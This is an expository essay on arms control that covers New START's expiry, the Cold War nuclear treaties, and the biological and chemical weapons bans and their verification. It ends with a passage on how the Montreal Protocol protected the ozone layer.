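The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed long-range warheads each by the end of 2012, but it included no inspections of its own. New START replaced it in February 2011 and lowered the limit to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The new limit required little further disarmament, since Russia reported 1,537 such warheads when the treaty took effect and the United States reported 1,800.

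New START mainly provided information. Twice a year, the two sides exchanged lists of their weapons and where they were. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to let them count the warheads. A cover over each warhead hid its design. This reduced the transparency–security trade-off, because the inspectors could check the number without learning much that would help them copy or defeat the weapon.

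Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but promised to stay within its limits. The treaty had already been extended the one time its terms allowed, and it expired on 5 February 2026.

| Agreement | Years in force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963 to now (63 years) | Still in force |
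| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 (5 years) | Ran its full term |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 (nearly 30 years) | The United States withdrew |
| SALT II | Never | The Senate never voted on it |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 (31 years) | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
| START | 1994–2009 (15 years) | Ran its full term |
| START II | Never | Russia abandoned it |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Never | Nine required ratifications are missing |
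| Moscow Treaty | 2003–2011 (nearly 8 years) | New START replaced it |
| New START | 2011–2026 (15 years) | Expired without a successor |

The six agreements that took effect and later ended lasted a median of 15 years. Expiry is not always a failure, since SALT I and START did what they were meant to do and negotiators expected to replace them. Nobody is negotiating a replacement for New START, however.

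### After New START

No binding agreement has replaced New START. In September 2025 Russian President Putin offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August without a new agreement. Both countries could quickly add warheads to missiles they already have, and neither can now inspect the other's bases to check whether it has done so.

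The three largest nuclear powers discussed the subject on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not mention limits on arsenals. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

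The promise of a dialogue is not new either. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have had a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on disarmament.

China has never accepted a numerical limit on its arsenal. It has consistently rejected three-way reductions with the United States and Russia, arguing that they have far more weapons and should make deep cuts first. China has about 620 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 usable American warheads and 4,400 Russian ones. Its objection resembles the Soviet one of 1964, since a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. But China is also expanding its arsenal. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles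 than either rival, though many fewer warheads.

China has shown slight signs of movement. Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen left out the usual demand that the others cut first. Trump said that when the United States asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether the Americans will give up 2,000 weapons. If that account is accurate, China has at least mentioned a condition, though one that Trump called hard to meet. The last formal US–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and China declined to hold another because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

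### Treaties and the end of the Cold War

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated). By the start of 2026 it had fallen 83%, to 12,187. The total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. The number available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has since risen to 9,745, according to Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The rise began while New START was in force. The treaty did not cover China, India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which have been adding warheads, or American and Russian weapons in storage.

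The great majority of the fall in nuclear arsenals since 1986 happened in the 1990s, according to Kristensen and colleagues. They dispute officials' frequent claim that arms control agreements caused it, and the timing of the American cuts supports them. The US stockpile fell from about 22,000 warheads in 1989 to about 11,000 in 1994, and START did not take effect until December 1994. Much of the reduction was in short-range weapons, which START did not cover. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of these weapons from service, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later, without a treaty or inspections.

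The end of the Cold War therefore explains most of the fall, because it removed the main reason for having so many weapons. The treaties also deserve some credit. Governments had already agreed on the main terms of START when they began these cuts, and the INF Treaty had shown each side that the other would let inspectors in. START also required the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers, which made the cuts slow and expensive to reverse when relations worsened. The negotiations may also have helped end the Cold War, in which case the two explanations overlap. I know of no way to quantify the treaties' share.

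### The sceptics and their critics

Sceptics of arms control think that even this gives the treaties too much credit. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, quotes the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but has no need to. It does need limits on Russia and China, but Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, argues that these countries want to overturn the existing order and are building weapons to do so.

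In effect, Trachtenberg denies that the prisoner's dilemma applies. If one side prefers a race to mutual restraint, because it expects to win or to gain by intimidation, even a well-designed treaty will not help.

*Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), from the same American think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, adds historical evidence. American officials expected the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, to persuade the Soviet Union to stop building offensive missiles. Instead, the total Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 15,000 warheads in 1972 to 40,000 in 1986, while the American one shrank. The treaty's supporters also warned that leaving it would set off an arms race, but the United States announced its withdrawal in 2001 and in May 2002 signed the Moscow Treaty, which reduced both sides' deployed weapons. Dodge argues that rivals follow their own political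 goals, exploit American restraint, and break agreements that become inconvenient.

The Soviet build-up is strong evidence against the theory behind the ABM Treaty. It is weaker evidence that the Soviet Union ignored limits, because SALT I did not limit warheads. The United States shares the blame for that omission, since it led in multiple-warhead missiles in 1972 and did not want to give them up. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia was too poor to begin an arms race. Putin later presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia tested in October 2025, as answers to American missile defences. Russia might have wanted them anyway, but the Moscow Treaty came too soon to show how Russia would respond to the withdrawal.

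Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in the Obama White House, accepts that Russia has violated several agreements, but argues that good treaties assume the other side may cheat and provide enough inspection to catch it before it gains a military advantage. The Krasnoyarsk radar fits this argument well, since American satellites spotted it years before it could have worked. The INF Treaty fits less well. Its inspections had ended long before the United States accused Russia of violating it, Russia deployed the missile anyway, and the only remedy the United States found was to leave the treaty.

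Wolfsthal and Trachtenberg agree more than their titles suggest. Wolfsthal writes that the Cold War treaties lasted because both sides shared the goal that neither should have a reason to strike first, and that the loss of confidence in this goal has done as much harm as anything. Trachtenberg thinks Moscow never shared that goal. They disagree largely about whether hostile governments can have a common interest in avoiding a war that would destroy them both while competing over everything else.

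The dates suggest that hostile powers can reach agreements, but that hostility limits what they will agree to. The 1963 test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and Nixon signed the 1972 agreements less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were unloading. Gray's saying is too strong if it means enemies cannot reach agreements. But the treaties of 1963 and 1972 left each side free to do most of what it wanted, and the deep cuts came only after Gorbachev had begun to improve relations.

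### How the attempts fared

Ten of the twelve attempts passed the first test by producing a signed agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the other two, the Baruch Plan and the 1964 freeze, when it was behind the United States in nuclear arms.

Seven passed the second test by entering into force for the key states. Counting the 1963 test ban is generous, because China and France stayed out and continued testing above ground. For the other six, the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia were the only key states at the time. A new treaty between the two would have more trouble passing the second test, since American officials now want China included.

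As far as outsiders can tell, both countries stayed within the main numerical limits of SALT I, START, the Moscow Treaty and New START, but compliance with other terms was worse. The serious breaches were the Soviet radar, Russia's missile and Russia's refusal to resume inspections under New START. Some treaties required little, which made compliance easier, most obviously for Russia in 2011.

The fourth test is whether the harm was lower than it would otherwise have been. The 1963 ban has the strongest case for passing, because it quickly ended fallout from American and Soviet tests. The INF Treaty probably passes too, because it removed a whole class of missiles before the Cold War ended. START may pass, because it made the cuts of the 1990s harder to reverse. SALT I probably fails, because both sides added many warheads under it. The ABM Treaty is hard to judge, because Wolfsthal concedes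 that the technology of the time could not have provided an effective defence anyway. Nobody has fought a nuclear war since 1945, but fear of retaliation and luck may explain that better than any treaty does.

The fifth test has the worst results. Only the 1963 test ban is still in force, and it does not limit how many weapons any country may have.

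## Biological and chemical weapons: two bans with different results

Governments tried to ban biological and chemical weapons completely, whereas the United States and Russia negotiated limits on nuclear weapons that both meant to keep. Biological weapons spread living organisms, such as anthrax bacteria, or the toxins they produce. Chemical weapons use manufactured poisons, such as mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war, but states could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

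Diplomats treated biological and chemical weapons together until about 1970, then wrote a separate treaty for each. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a large inspectorate. Comparing the two is the closest the record comes to an experiment on what inspections add, although the treaties also come from very different periods.

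### Nixon's decision and the 1972 treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stock and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He added toxins three months later, and asked for nothing in return. The United States had worked on these weapons since the Second World War, but officials doubted their value. A disease takes days to disable a soldier, sunlight kills many germs, and the wind can carry them back to the attacker's own troops. Nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. The country also had an interest in discouraging a weapon that could kill huge numbers of people and that poor countries could afford.

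Britain had proposed in 1968 to ban biological weapons first, because talks on chemical weapons were making no progress. The Soviet Union objected until 1971, then agreed. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972, entered into force in March 1975 and now has 190 members, according to NTI, an American group that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction.

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. This wording also covers organisms that nobody could make in 1972. In *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, Berman (2026) argues that the treaty already obliges states to prevent the misuse of artificially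 made DNA, though few have passed laws that do so. However, finding anthrax in a laboratory does little to prove a violation.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, and Western governments thought the weapons so unattractive that a ban was worth having anyway. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Since 1987 members have also had to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many do not, and nobody checks the reports.

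### What the Soviet Union did after signing

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It already had a biological weapons programme when it signed, and then greatly expanded the programme. From 1973 much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Wasil and colleagues put its staff at more than 50,000, a figure that probably includes people in laboratories run by the army and other ministries.

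The planners wanted smallpox and plague to use against American cities, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Other agents were for targets behind the front line, and one branch worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Scientists also developed antibiotic-resistant strains. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of receiving the order. He also said that Soviet officials assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had a secret programme too.

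On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found the explanation plausible. After President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, American and Russian researchers worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

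The United States had asked Moscow about the outbreak in 1980 but could not prove anything and had no right to visit the site. The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders then pressed Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts were evasive, but the visitors saw a chamber built for testing explosives and heard a scientist mention work on smallpox. Alibek defected to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in far more detail.

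Yeltsin ordered the programme closed that year, but Russia never let foreigners into the army's main biological laboratories. The American government still believes that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### Why the verification protocol collapsed

In 1991 members asked a group of experts whether inspections could work. The group studied 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. Negotiations on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages, which worked as follows:

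1. Members would declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, many of their vaccine plants and some other sites.
2. A new organisation would visit a sample of the declared sites, chosen at random, to encourage accurate declarations.
3. If a declaration looked wrong or incomplete, the organisation could ask for an explanation and propose a visit.
4. Any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation, including at a site that nobody had declared.

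The organisation would probably have had about 200 staff and cost $30 million a year. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes to the wording could make it acceptable.

The United States objected mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities" (quoted by Wasil and colleagues). Thousands of breweries, universities and drug companies have equipment that can grow germs, and most would not have been on the list of declared facilities. The United States also feared that visits would reveal weaknesses in its biodefences, and that some countries would use the protocol to attack controls on exports of sensitive technology.

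Drug and biotechnology companies worried that inspections would expose their trade secrets. A product's value can depend on a particular strain of microbe or the conditions for growing it, and documents or a swab could reveal either. Companies also feared that a visit would start rumours that they were making weapons.

Supporters of the draft, who included most of America's allies, replied that hosts would control what visitors saw on random visits and could cover up sensitive equipment even during an investigation. Chemical companies already accepted stricter inspections. Supporters also said the protocol did not need to catch every cheat, because it would force a cheating government either to lie about its declared sites or to build secret ones, and both would increase the risk of exposure. Some critics added that the United States itself had insisted on several of the limits that weakened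 the visits.

These replies address the companies' objections better than Mahley's. The American objections also conflict, because visits intrusive enough to catch more cheats would have exposed more secrets. The transparency–security trade-off is most severe here. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a small germ plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research. An inspector who found similar equipment in Russia would probably have suspected a violation.

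Russia, China and Iran had their own objections, so the protocol might have failed even with American support. Members have met regularly since 2002 but have not resumed negotiating it. Hart writes in *Biological arms control* that the most divisive issue at the main meetings of 2016 and 2017 was whether to even name a binding agreement as a goal.

### How the chemical ban works

Talks on chemical weapons dragged on until the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of on-site inspections in 1987, and in 1990 it and the United States agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. It bans the development, production, storage, transfer and use of chemical weapons. Its members set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to carry it out.

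Each member must declare any chemical weapons it has and the factories that made them. OPCW inspectors check the declaration, seal the stores and watch the weapons being destroyed. Members must also report on their chemical industries, using three lists. The first contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin. The second includes an ingredient of mustard gas that manufacturers also use in ink. The third covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that now goes into plastics. Inspectors routinely visit plants that handle more than set amounts of the listed chemicals, compare the equipment with the records, and can take samples.

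A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection of any site at short notice. The accused state cannot refuse, although it may shield equipment unrelated to the suspicion. The OPCW's 41-member executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The right to demand an inspection is stronger than any power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no member has ever used it. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, clear a state that might still be guilty and invite that state to demand an inspection in return.

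The treaty also limits trade with non-members. Members may not sell them any chemical on the first list or, since 2000, the second, and non-member buyers of chemicals on the third must certify that they will use them peacefully. American manufacturers estimated that they could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify. They had also helped to design the inspections. The drug companies of 2001 had no such reason to support the biological protocol, since it would have cost them nothing if the United States stayed out.

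### Destroying the stockpiles

Eight countries declared chemical weapons: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. On 7 July 2023 American workers destroyed the last declared weapon at a plant in Kentucky. By then inspectors from the OPCW had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023), of which Russia had owned about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Members had also declared 97 factories for making the weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses, according to NACWC, the Indian government's office for the treaty.

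Destroying the chemical weapons took much longer than planned. The treaty set a deadline of 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes the early delays to technical complications and environmental concerns. For instance, Americans living near the stockpiles objected to burning nerve agents. Neither country seems to have been trying to keep its weapons, and inspectors could see how much remained.

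### Syria and the poisonings

Syria is the worst known violator. In August 2013, during the country's civil war, a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped arrange a deal, and President Assad's government joined the treaty and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW announced that all of it had been destroyed. CNN (2016) reported that, in the same announcement, the OPCW said efforts were continuing to clarify Syria's declaration and to address the "ongoing use of toxic chemicals as weapons" there.

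Syria had kept some weapons back. Its forces used sarin again in 2017 and often dropped chlorine. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but it is on none of the three lists because so many industries need it. Russia blocked action in the Security Council. In 2018 OPCW members voted, over Russian objections, to let the organisation name those responsible for attacks. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Assad kept hidden weapons despite both steps.

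Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government has helped inspectors look for chemical weapons that Assad's government left out of its 2013 declaration. In August 2026 the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

Assassins have also used nerve agents. North Korea, which is not a member, is widely blamed for killing its leader's half-brother with VX at a Malaysian airport in 2017. Britain accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that later killed a local woman. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent in 2020. Russia denied involvement in both cases. OPCW laboratories identified the poisons, and members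 added Novichok agents to the first list in 2019, but the OPCW had already certified that Russia's declared stock was gone. The United States has accused Russian troops of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the OPCW has found riot-control gas, which the treaty forbids in war, in samples from Ukrainian trenches.

### Staff, money and powers

| | Biological ban | Chemical ban |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 or 4 | About 500 |
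| Yearly budget | About $2.1 million | About $91 million |
| Routine inspections of industry | None | 210 planned for 2026 |
| Inspections at a member's demand | None | Any site, at short notice (never used) |
| Response to violations | Complaint to the Security Council | Loss of rights, recommended sanctions, referral to the UN |

The biological figure comes from the guide *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022), and the chemical budget is more than 40 times as large. OPCW (2025) members approved €83 million for 2026, including €33 million for verification. Before the pandemic the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India urged it to return to that number. Even that many inspections would reach fewer than one in twenty of the roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites each year, although inspectors go more often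 to the plants that pose the greatest risk.

Both bodies depend on members to pay their dues. In 2017 unpaid bills nearly closed the biological treaty's three-person support unit, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017). In November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its 2026 budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full, as Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Its director-general told staff that operations would pause in December, which may interrupt the work in Syria. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

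### Three explanations of the difference

Verification is the simplest explanation for the different results, but not a complete one. Wasil and colleagues write that inspection powers were vital to the chemical ban and that their absence undermined the biological one. Inspections made the destruction of 72,304 tonnes believable to people who did not trust Russia or the United States. But they did not stop Syria from hiding weapons, and most members of the biological ban have probably complied without inspections. The United States voluntarily destroyed its own germ weapons before the treaty took effect.

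Military usefulness explains some of this. Most governments gave up biological weapons easily because they saw little use for them. Chemical weapons had also lost much of their appeal to the great powers by 1990, because modern armies have masks and protective suits. But chemical weapons still work against people without that protection, which is consistent with their use in Syria, where most of the victims were civilians. Usefulness is a poor explanation for the Soviet program, which devoted tens of thousands of people to biological weapons that the United States had dismissed as nearly useless. Governments can disagree about what a weapon is worth, and the treaty offered no protection against a government that valued biological weapons highly.

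The third explanation is that biological work is easier to hide. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent, which requires special ingredients and large, guarded stores. Germs multiply, so a government can keep a few vials in a freezer and grow a stockpile within weeks, in tanks normally used to make vaccines. Traces of sarin have almost no innocent explanation, whereas anthrax occurs naturally in soil.

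False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose inspectors visit 500 biological plants, one of which is making weapons. They have a 50% chance of recognising it, and they wrongly suspect 2% of the others. On average they will raise about ten false alarms and 0.5 correct ones, so fewer than 5% of their alarms will be correct. These numbers are invented, but the same difficulty arises whenever violations are rare and legitimate work looks suspicious.

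The greater ease of hiding biological weapons is probably the most important reason for the different results, because it also helps to explain why only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Governments and companies accept inspections more readily when the results are likely to be informative. But the ease of hiding biological weapons can be exaggerated. A programme as large as the Soviet one needed factories, a test site and thousands of people who could talk, and a few days of visits in 1991 turned up suspicious evidence. Inspections in the 1970s might have forced the Soviet Union to keep its programme smaller.

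The dates of the two treaties also matter, because the Soviet Union would have refused inspections for either kind of weapon in 1972, while Russia had accepted them for both missiles and chemical weapons by 1993. If diplomats had waited until the 1990s to ban biological weapons, they might have obtained a stronger treaty, but the world would have had no ban for two decades.

### Talks on the biological ban in 2026

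Members of the biological weapons ban agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening it, which put verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and in December 2025 it failed to agree on a final report. A separate dispute over rules of procedure has also kept the annual meeting of members from doing substantive work, according to CBW Events (2025), which publishes daily accounts of the talks.

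The group held an extra session in February 2026. By then delegates had provisionally accepted about 70% of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2026), but substantial problems remained in the rest. In August they made more progress on a body to review advances in science, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They still disagreed over transfers of technology, a dispute that also troubled the protocol a quarter-century ago. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and know-how, but others want to keep the right to refuse exports that could help someone make weapons.

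After August, negotiators had only five scheduled days left, 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Even if they agreed on everything, they would produce recommendations to that conference rather than inspections.

### Verdicts on the five tests

The biological ban passes the first two tests. Governments signed it, and it is in force for the United States, Russia, China and nearly every other country with an advanced biotechnology industry, though not for Israel. It fails the third because the Soviet Union, one of its most important members, violated it on a huge scale for almost 20 years. South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Most other members have probably complied, but no one can verify this.

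The effect of the biological weapons ban on harm is unproven. The United States renounced these weapons before the treaty, the Soviet programme grew after it, and American officials suspected about ten countries of having biological weapons programmes in 1989, up from four in 1972. The ban may still have discouraged other governments by making such work illegal and shameful. It passes the fifth test after 51 years in force. The 2001 protocol, a separate attempt, failed the first test because no country signed it.

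The chemical ban also passes the first test and largely passes the second. It has 193 members, including every country that has declared a stockpile. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. North Korea is the most serious gap, since South Korea estimates that it has 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. On the third test, the members with the largest stocks destroyed what they had declared, but Syria cheated and Russia very probably did too.

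The chemical ban probably passes the fourth test, though the 72,304 tonnes overstate its effect. In 1985, before the treaty, the US Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American stock, and Russia had little use for its ageing weapons. But without the treaty, both countries could have replaced old weapons with new ones, and Syria would have had far more sarin to use after 2013. The ban has been in force for 29 years without losing a member, so it also passes the fifth test.

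## The ozone layer

Under the weapons treaties, governments mostly agreed to give up something that few of them were using. To protect the ozone layer, nearly every country had to stop using chemicals that were in its refrigerators, spray cans and foam cushions. Because success depended on their combined effort, a country could free ride on the cuts others made.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. A thin layer of it, mostly 15 to 30 km up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The main threat to this layer came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that chemists at General Motors developed around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants.

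### From a warning to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous because they were stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. It can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way.

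Many Americans stopped buying spray cans before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway did much the same. The European Community cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by only 30%. CFCs were easy to replace in aerosols because butane and similar propellants were cheaper. But refrigeration, foam and the cleaning of electronics used more CFCs every year, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

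Meanwhile, forecasts of ozone loss had fallen. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it expected only 2–4%. When governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, they promised to do research and share information but did not commit to cutting CFCs.

Two months later, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and its cause was still in dispute during the talks that followed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators did not base their case on the hole, though it surely made the public more worried.

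On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Firm evidence that chlorine caused the ozone hole came out within weeks. In London in June 1990, members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries to 1996.

### How the protocol works

The limits apply to each country's production and "consumption", which means production plus imports minus exports. Governments can calculate consumption from the records of a few chemical companies and the customs service, without tracking millions of refrigerators. Members report the figures every year.

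Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list through a procedure called adjustment. An adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, though in practice members have always decided by consensus. It binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustment made it safe to start with a modest treaty, because a government that wanted more in 1987 could expect to get it once the evidence improved.

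Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of these chemicals per person a year got ten extra years to meet each target. Many still saw little reason to join. China and India used only a small percentage of all CFCs in 1986, but they had more than a third of the world's population, and most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. Both refused to sign at Montreal, arguing that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the alternatives.

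The London meeting therefore created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. A factory that needs $2 million of new equipment to make CFC-free refrigerators can apply for the $2 million. The fund started with $240 million for three years, a third of it conditional on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

### How the trade bans worked

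The protocol also forbade members to buy CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and to sell CFCs to them starting in 1993. Members had to stop importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes a country's choice. Ten countries make and trade products containing CFCs. As in the Great Lakes example, a country that cuts loses a net 1, so without a trade ban it does better to stay out. Now suppose the trade with each other country is worth 0.25, and members trade only with members. The tenth country faces these losses:

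| Others that have joined | Loss from joining | Loss from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 2.25 |

If two other countries are members, a country that joins loses the net 1 plus its trade with the seven outsiders. If all nine others are members, it loses only the net 1 by joining, but loses its trade with all nine by staying out. Joining becomes the better choice once seven others are in, and each new member makes it more attractive to the rest.

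The difficulty is getting to seven. The protocol dealt with this by taking effect only when at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so the earliest members could be sure they would not cut themselves off from most of the market.

The bans also largely avoid Barrett's problem of punishments that hurt the countries imposing them. In the example, nine members each lose 0.25 to make the outsider lose 2.25. The members' chemical companies may even gain, since the ban removes a competitor and stops production from moving abroad to escape the limits.

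The effect of the trade bans is hard to measure, because countries that joined to avoid them never faced them. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, had an obvious reason to fear the bans and joined in 1992. China and India had large home markets and less to lose from a ban, and they held out until rich countries offered money. The bans probably did most to bring in exporters, while large, poor countries probably joined mainly because of the fund.

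### Why American cuts paid for themselves

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated what the protocol would be worth to the United States. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members cut | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Only the United States cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

Almost all of the estimated benefit came from preventing more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Estimates that cover almost two centuries are shaky, and they depend heavily on the value placed on distant deaths. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of fifty, they would still have exceeded the cost. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which was generally wary of regulation, also concluded that the benefits were far larger than the costs.

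The United States was therefore better off making cuts even if other countries did not, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. This is seldom true of greenhouse gases. It still wanted a treaty, because cuts by other countries would bring it another $2.2 trillion in benefits at no extra cost. It could also make a credible threat, since Congress was considering bills to restrict imports from countries that did not act.

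The protocol may therefore have only recorded cuts that rich countries would have made anyway. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that this was true, at least at first. Many countries cut their CFC use in the late 1980s by much more than the protocol required, and the pattern of cuts was consistent with each country acting in its own interest. But some of those countries may have moved early because they expected tighter limits. The argument is also weak for the 1990s, when the fund paid for cuts in poorer countries.

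### DuPont and the substitutes

The timing of DuPont's decisions only partly fits a popular explanation of the treaty, which is that the company had found substitutes for CFCs and wanted governments to ban the old product. DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought regulation in the 1970s and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new limits looked unlikely. In 1986 it and other American producers came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years, but only if regulation created a market for them, since they would cost more than CFCs. It did not agree to stop making CFCs until March 1988, six months after the signing, when a panel led by NASA, the American space agency, reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too.

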